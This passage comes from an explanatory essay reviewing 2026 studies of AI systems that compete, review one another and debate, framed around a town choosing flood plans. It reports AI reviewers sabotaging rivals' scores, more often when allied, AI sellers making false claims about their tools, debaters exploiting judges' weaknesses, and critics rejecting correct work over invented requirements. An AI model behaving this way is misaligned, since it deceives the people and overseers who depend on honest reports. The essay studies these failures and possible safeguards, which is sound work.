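Competition made the models far more hostile and boastful. One dismissed its rivals' ideas for protecting privacy as "surrender documents dressed in reformist rhetoric". The effect was much smaller when the models had to find the answer to a factual question, where aggressiveness rose only from 0.08 to 0.31. Flood plans are more like the research proposals, because they have no single right answer.

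Some of this aggressiveness may have been useful criticism. The scoring instructions counted language that treats a rival's ideas as incomplete or inferior, as well as personal insults. System A's comment about the flooded village might have scored as aggressive, even though the engineer needs to read it. The researchers checked the factual claims in the essays as a whole, and the average rating fell from 0.50 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. They didn't check separately whether the attacks were true.

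The instructions also combined competition with a threat of removal, so either could have caused the change, and a town can hold a contest without making that threat.

The neutral judge was another AI model that commented on the proposals after every round. It scored qualities such as detail and feasibility and pointed out drawbacks. Its instructions didn't mention insults, yet aggressiveness in the research proposals fell by almost 90 percent. Regular feedback on substance may therefore achieve much of what a rule on tone would. On factual questions, however, the competitors' accuracy fell from 20 to 10 percent when they had a neutral judge, possibly because the feedback discouraged them from trying different answers.

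When a biased judge praised one competitor whatever it wrote, the models were still less aggressive than without a judge, but most became much more flattering and two boasted slightly more. An engineer with an obvious favourite might get similar flattery.

Ma and colleagues also let the competitors vote on the worst proposal. This reduced hostility, but the votes became more tactical over time. Scapegoating, which means marking down an opponent to protect oneself, rose from 0.08 in the first round of the essay task to 0.42 in the third. A town that has the proposers judge each other's plans would likely see similar tactical voting.

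Aggressiveness fell from 1.59 to 0.90 in the research proposals and from 1.17 to 0.96 in the essays when there were ten competitors instead of four. This fits evidence that human candidates attack less when they have more rivals, but the larger group also included several less aggressive models.

### Marking down a rival's work

An insult may be sincere, but a reviewer who scores a paper lower than it deserves is being dishonest. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI reviewers do this. In a simulated scientific conference, 50 AI researchers submitted papers and reviewed each other's work for ten rounds. The conference accepted the best 27 percent of papers, so every reviewer was also a competitor. The 50 researchers included two alliances of five.

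The simulation gave each reviewer the honest score for a rival's paper. The reviewer could report that score or sabotage the rival by reporting a score two levels lower. Dishonest reviews had a 1 percent chance of being audited, which would stop the reviewer from submitting papers for two rounds. The table shows how often reviewers chose sabotage when alliances were allowed.

| Model | Limit on submissions | Reviewers outside alliances | Alliance members |
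|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Same for everyone | 12% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Higher after good scores | 20% | 80% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | Same for everyone | 13% | 30% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | Higher after good scores | 11% | 32% |

Reviewers outside the alliances usually declined to cheat, but scruples may not have been the reason. A lone reviewer gains little from sabotage in a large contest, for the same reason that attacks gain little. Suppose a reviewer removes one accepted paper, and 100 rejected papers have an equal chance of taking its place. A reviewer who wrote two of the rejected papers gains only a 2 percent chance of an extra acceptance. An alliance whose five members wrote two each gains a 10 percent chance, at the same risk of an audit.

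To see how much this incentive mattered, the researchers told alliance members to count only their own papers. DeepSeek members still cheated 39 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for outsiders. Qwen members cheated 26 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for outsiders. Belonging to an alliance seems to encourage more sabotage than the rewards explain, although the models may have assumed that allies were supposed to behave this way.

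AI proposers might likewise favour each other just because somebody has told them they are on the same side. The town should therefore avoid telling them which other proposers come from the same company.

Rules that make future opportunities depend on past scores can also encourage sabotage. Li and colleagues ran larger simulations with simple programs that only tried to maximise their number of accepted papers. These programs sabotaged 10 percent of the time when everyone had the same submission limit, but 61 percent when the limit depended on past scores. The AI models sabotaged much less often, and only DeepSeek's rate rose under the score-based limit. Still, if the town lets proposers with better ratings write more comments, the proposers shouldn't supply the ratings.

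The experiment made sabotage unusually easy because it offered dishonesty as an explicit choice and reviewers didn't have to invent a reason for the low score. A proposer that has to explain what is wrong with C's wetland may cheat less often, but a convincing false explanation would do more damage than a low score.

### Artificial audiences and newer models

AI models played nearly all the audiences in these experiments, and AI auditors did most of the checking for lies and insults. When people reviewed 50 sessions from the Bidding Arena, they agreed with the AI client's choice 96 percent of the time and mostly agreed with the auditor. But these reviewers only read the sessions and did not experience the consequences of a bad choice, such as a website delivered a week late.

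The learning was also brief in the two best-known studies. The Bidding Arena included one revision, and El and Zou made one pass through the training examples. El and Zou trained two small models, and the models used as bidders and debaters are now well behind the best systems. A more capable model might be more honest, or its lies might be harder to detect.

A newer experiment, *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of these problems. It created markets for real software tools that collect data from Amazon or Instagram. Ten tools competed in each market, and AI sellers wrote their descriptions. The sellers were instructed only to get their tool chosen more often, and the instructions did not mention rivals or honesty. AI buyers read the descriptions and picked a tool for each question. The researchers had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which choices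 would succeed.

In tests of sellers based on five current models, the descriptions came to overstate what the tools could do under every model. On Amazon, sellers using Gemini 3.8 Flash ended up making 4.7 claims per description that contradicted the evidence they had been given, while those using the other four models made at most 0.8.

With those four models, buyers remained about as successful as before, although the best tool often lost customers to other capable ones. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied each other until their descriptions were almost the same, and buyers started choosing tools by their position in the list. The buyers' success on Amazon fell from 89 percent to about 30, hardly better than choosing at random. The sellers caused this drop by exaggerating their own tools, so a ban on criticising rivals wouldn't have prevented it.

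Choosing an honest model is harder than these differences suggest, because a model can be honest in one task and not in another. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ranked six models by how much they manipulated in several situations and found almost no relationship between the rankings from different situations. The model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least in a sales task.

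In the sales task, an AI seller answered a buyer's factual questions about a product. The product's quality affected the share of false or misleading answers much more than the seller's instructions or promised rewards did. A proposer with a sound flood plan may therefore seem honest until it has to defend a bad one. Before letting proposers comment on each other's plans, the town could give each proposer a plan with a known flaw, along with a better rival plan, and see what it writes about both.

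## Whether judges decide better after AI systems criticise each other

A proposer's false claims do less harm if a rival exposes them before the judge decides. Researchers have studied this idea, known as *AI debate*, since Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too complicated to judge directly. Two systems defend opposing answers in short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so systems trained to win debates would learn to be honest.

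There is a mathematical argument that judges decide better when AI systems criticise each other. A judge with one adviser can settle any question whose answer has a proof short enough to check (the class NP). With two opposed debaters who argue perfectly, the same judge can settle many more (the class PSPACE). For example, nobody can write out every possible course of a long board game, but one debater can claim that white wins, the other can name black's best reply, and they can continue until the judge only has to check one final position. Real debaters don't argue perfectly, and some arguments are persuasive but too hard for the judge to evaluate. System C, for instance, could submit a thousand-page model of its wetland containing an error that none of its rivals can find.

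In the first experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. When debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. These debaters could select evidence but not invent it, so their task was very different from writing comments on a flood plan.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments with written arguments from 2022 to 2024, which had mixed results. Short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In later experiments, debates helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. But when judges had the same information as the debaters, they didn't consistently do better with a debate than on their own. All of these studies measured accuracy.

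### People and AI models as judges

Judges may do well after a debate because they already knew the answer. To rule this out, Carro and colleagues recorded what people believed beforehand. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Participants first said what they believed about the technology in general, and the researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs. Participants then chose between two specific statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Another group had a *consultancy* instead, in which a single AI system argued for one of the statements, true or false, and answered questions.

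| Format | People | Right before | Right after | Switched from false to true | Switched from true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

The last two columns, calculated from the published percentages, are the best evidence that debate helped people tell true statements from false ones. Of the people who started with the false statement, 35 percent switched to the true one, while only 11 percent of those who started with the true statement abandoned it. After a consultancy, people were about as likely to switch in either direction, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

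After improving, people were right only slightly more than half the time. They had started below 50 percent, partly because the researchers had made the false statements plausible. Final accuracy was nine percentage points higher after a debate than after a consultancy, but the groups were so small that chance could explain the difference.

People who were more confident after reading a debate were more often right. Of everyone who read one and then answered alone, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61 percent were right. Of the roughly one quarter who rated their confidence at 85 or more, 75 percent were right. Majority votes also helped. When the researchers combined the answers of three people who had read the same debate, the majority was right 62.5 percent of the time, up from 43 percent before the debate. Group discussion added nothing, so a town committee might do just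 as well if its members voted separately.

The experiment can't show how debate affects general trust. Participants had to choose one of two statements, and they rated their confidence in that choice rather than in the debaters. Hearing two AI systems contradict each other might have made participants warier of both.

The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. The table shows the percentage of correct choices when the researchers hadn't told the judge what to believe.

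| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant, though Claude Sonnet 4's decline came close. The AI judges faced the same forced choice, so these figures also measure only discrimination. All of them except Gemma were right more often than people, even after debates that made them less accurate, probably because they already knew many of the facts.

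Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when the debaters know more than the judge, but not so much more that the judge can't follow them. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability, and Gemma too far below them. They call this explanation tentative because they didn't vary the gap in ability directly. A town that wants an AI judge should test the model it plans to use, with and without the rivals' comments.

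Adding more AI judges does not reliably improve decisions. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone correct judge switched to the majority's answer 26 percent of the time, while a lone incorrect judge changed its answer 18 percent of the time. Forcing the panels to agree made them less accurate. However, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent in panels of seven judges from different model families.

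### When a critic helps the judge check an answer

Debaters in that experiment had to defend whichever statement they were given. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a setup closer to commenting on a plan. A proposer writes an answer, a critic says whether it is right and why, and a weaker model acts as judge and accepts or rejects the answer. The critic is free to agree with the proposer, and both the critic and the judge see the whole problem and the answer. In the comparison condition, only the proposer argues.

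The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The researchers scored judges with a measure called macro-F1. Let P be the share of accepted answers that are correct, and R the share of correct answers that the judge accepts:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They calculated the same figure for rejected answers and averaged the two, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. The table shows how the critic changed this score (0 to 100) and how often the judge made each kind of mistake, as a percentage of all answers. The last column shows the percentage of the judge's correct decisions in which it had done its own checking. Arrows show the change from the proposer arguing alone to the full debate.

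| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7 → 18.5 | 2.5 → 0.8 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3 → 8.3 | 0.8 → 0.0 | 88 → 91 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 16.0 → 8.7 | 3.5 → 3.4 | 99 → 98 |
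| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 13.5 → 13.5 | 4.6 → 3.4 | 82 → 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 13.3 → 14.9 | 10.3 → 7.5 | 67 → 53 |

These judges could reject an answer, so the results show how readily they trusted answers overall as well as how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 75 of the 120 puzzles. After hearing only the proposer, the judge accepted 96 answers, 22 of them wrong. With a critic, it accepted 85, including all 75 correct ones. Criticism here lowered the share of answers accepted from 80 to 71 percent, closer to the 62.5 percent that were correct.

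The critic made no difference in the last two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those judges also checked less once they had a critique to read. In one case, a program gave the wrong output when the input was zero, and the gpt-oss critic pointed to that input. The judge accepted the program anyway, wrongly claiming that it had a special rule for zero. Since the two problems occurred together in only five pairings, it isn't clear which matters more.

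Criticism also helps less when the judge is better. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen judge with a model as large as the critic, the gain from criticism on programming problems shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge simpler instructions cut the gain to 7.3 points, because that judge then did better without a critic.

Two further tests bear on what proposers should be allowed to write. In the first, two proposers each defended their own answer without seeing the other's, much as they would if a town allowed only praise. The larger Qwen judge did not clearly do better or worse than with a single proposer, and the smaller one did worse. In the second, the judge read only the critic's first statement and none of the replies. In the three pairings where criticism helped, the judge did as well as with a full debate and reached the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the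 time, so one page of comments may be enough.

But the critic in these experiments had no answer of its own to promote, and agreed with most of the answers it read. A rival has a reason to object to every competing plan, so the results are better evidence for using independent reviewers than for letting rivals criticise each other.

### The last word and the debater's own opinion

If proposers take turns replying to each other, the one who goes last may have an advantage. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, compared debates in which both sides wrote at the same time with debates in which the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest statement before answering. Four AI models debated 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, before an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the models took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the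 debates in every pairing but one. A town can avoid this advantage by collecting all the comments at once.

The researchers had also measured each model's own opinion, by asking it every question five times and then rewording the question. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the opinion they had given. This fits the hope that a lie is harder to defend, but the judge's own preferences could also explain it. The judge chose the same side of a given question about 85 percent of the time, whichever model defended it. If the judge shared most of the debaters' opinions, sincere debaters would usually have been on the side it already preferred.

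Well-written arguments weren't a sign of sincerity. A different AI model compared single arguments without knowing what the debaters believed, and rated those that went against the debater's own opinion as clearer and more relevant. When debaters could choose a side after reading that the judge disagreed with them, they often argued the judge's side instead of their own. A proposer that knows the engineer prefers walls might likewise criticise walls less, so the town should keep such preferences private.

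The study shows only what persuades the judge. It doesn't measure how well the judge can tell better answers from worse ones, because the questions had no agreed answer, or general trust, because the judge had to name a winner every time.

Debaters trained to win may also learn what persuades a particular judge. The 2026 paper by Carro and colleagues cites an experiment in which training on debates made answers to math problems more accurate but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In a separate 2026 experiment, models trained through debate were less likely to exploit flaws in their scoring than models trained on ordinary AI feedback.

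### Flaws that AI critics invent

A critic that rejects everything will catch every flaw, so the share of flaws a critic catches means little without its rate of false alarms. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, measured both rates for AI reviewers of computer chip designs. The test used 114 pairs of designs, each with one correct and one faulty design, and each reviewer saw one design at a time. The table shows six of the twelve reviewers.

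| Reviewer | Faulty designs accepted | Correct designs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Anyone who relied on GPT-4.1 would use only 2 of the 114 faulty designs but reject 67 of the 114 correct ones. It accepted about 21 percent of the designs, although half were correct. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 51 percent, and both its ability to tell correct designs from faulty ones and its overall level of trust were nearly perfect.

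Reviewers rejected correct designs because they misapplied the rules of the design language or invented requirements that the specification didn't contain. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models reviewing ordinary software also gave confident reasons based on unstated requirements. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) describes AI reviewers of scientific papers that criticised figures they had never received. A town could require each comment to name the requirement that the plan breaks and the page where the problem appears.

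It also matters whether a reviewer gives its verdict before or after its reasoning. Mahmud first had models give a verdict and then explain it. When GPT-4.1 had to work through the design before giving its verdict, its accuracy rose from 70 to 86 percent, mostly because it rejected fewer correct designs. Asking a model the same question five times and taking the majority answer didn't help, because it usually repeated the same mistake.

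False alarms seem to be rarer in reviews of scientific papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into copies of 30 recent papers and gave the altered and unaltered copies to twelve AI reviewers. On the unaltered copies, most reviewers had false-positive rates below 10 percent, and complaints about mathematics were the main source of false positives. But the researchers counted only clear complaints, so they would have missed vague, unfair criticisms.

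The critics tested by Elasky and colleagues objected to 1 to 3 percent of correct puzzle answers and 4 to 16 percent of correct programs. The smallest critic had the highest rate and was about four times as likely to object to a wrong program as to a correct one. That is about the same ratio as for the invented rivals, whose allegations raised the chance of a flaw from 30 to 63 percent.

The effect of false criticism on correct work depends on who acts on it. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempt 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and it got 52 right. Either the same model or gpt-oss-20b, a model from another company, then reviewed each answer, and Gemini could revise any answer the reviewer rejected.

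| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 64 |

The first reviewer caught more mistakes than gpt-oss-20b, but its rejections were much less informative. It was 2.5 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one, while gpt-oss-20b was about 29 times as likely. The first reviewer accepted only 41 answers, although 52 were correct. gpt-oss-20b accepted 72, partly because 16 percent of its reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances.

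The 18 false rejections did little damage because the original model kept its correct answer in 15 cases. In the other three, it switched to a wrong answer. The town can't rely on its engineer to keep correct plans as often. If the engineer discarded every answer that drew an objection, all 18 correct answers would be lost.

Despite these results, critics may not always need to come from a different model family. The proposer and critic in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues were the same model, and the best of those critics rarely invented flaws. It may matter more whether the critic has seen earlier drafts. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a report on an AI system for open mathematical problems, describes a critic that had followed the earlier drafts of an incomplete solution and accepted it seven times. A fresh critic rejected every version. Neither kind of critic was reliable, though. On another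 problem, the critic rejected every version of a solution that human referees considered correct apart from minor revisions.

Unlike these critics, proposers would gain from having a rival's plan rejected. Competing AI systems have already lied to win, so proposers' false-alarm rates could be higher.

### From answers to plans

In most of these experiments, researchers could score the judges against known right answers, which nobody has for flood plans. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics could help with long-term planning by breaking a vague judgement into smaller claims that a judge can check, though they say their experiments don't test this. A judge could check the claim that a plan would flood the village, but not whether a wetland is worth more to the town than a cheaper wall.

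Even in programming, the right answer can depend on how someone reads the question. Elasky and colleagues audited a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks and found problems with the instructions or the tests in 57 percent of them. One task was to produce a series of dates as long as a given range, counting the first and last day. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the official test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge accepted them, but they all failed the test. Similarly, if the town asks for a plan that "protects residents" without saying whose residents, systems A and B can disagree about whether that includes the village downstream without either of them lying.

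How a wall performs doesn't reliably show whether the engineer chose well either. A badly designed wall can stand for thirty years if no large flood comes, and a good one can fail in a flood nobody could reasonably have planned for. To find out whether comments help an engineer choose, researchers would need many plans, or a simulated river where they could test each plan against thousands of floods.

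In a two-sided debate, evidence against one answer is evidence for the other. With three plans, a fatal flaw in B's wall doesn't help the judge choose between pumps and a wetland. The town could compare plans two at a time, and Mahmud found that most AI reviewers picked the correct chip design more reliably when they saw both versions together. But weaker reviewers often changed their choice when the order was reversed, usually preferring whichever design came first. Errors also accumulate over several rounds. In a knockout contest among eight plans, the best plan has to win three rounds. If the judge picks the better of two plans 80 percent of the time, the best plan's chance of winning all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent.

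A knockout contest also produces a winner even when every plan is bad. Irving and colleagues allowed for debates about a proposed action as well as a question, so the town could hold a separate debate on each plan about whether to build it or leave the river alone. The engineer could then reject all three. If two plans passed, the engineer would still have to rate them on a common scale to tell which was better.

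None of these experiments had judges rate three or more plans, with the option of refusing them all, before and after reading the rivals' criticisms. Only that design would show how criticism affects both judges' ability to tell good plans from bad ones and their general trust.
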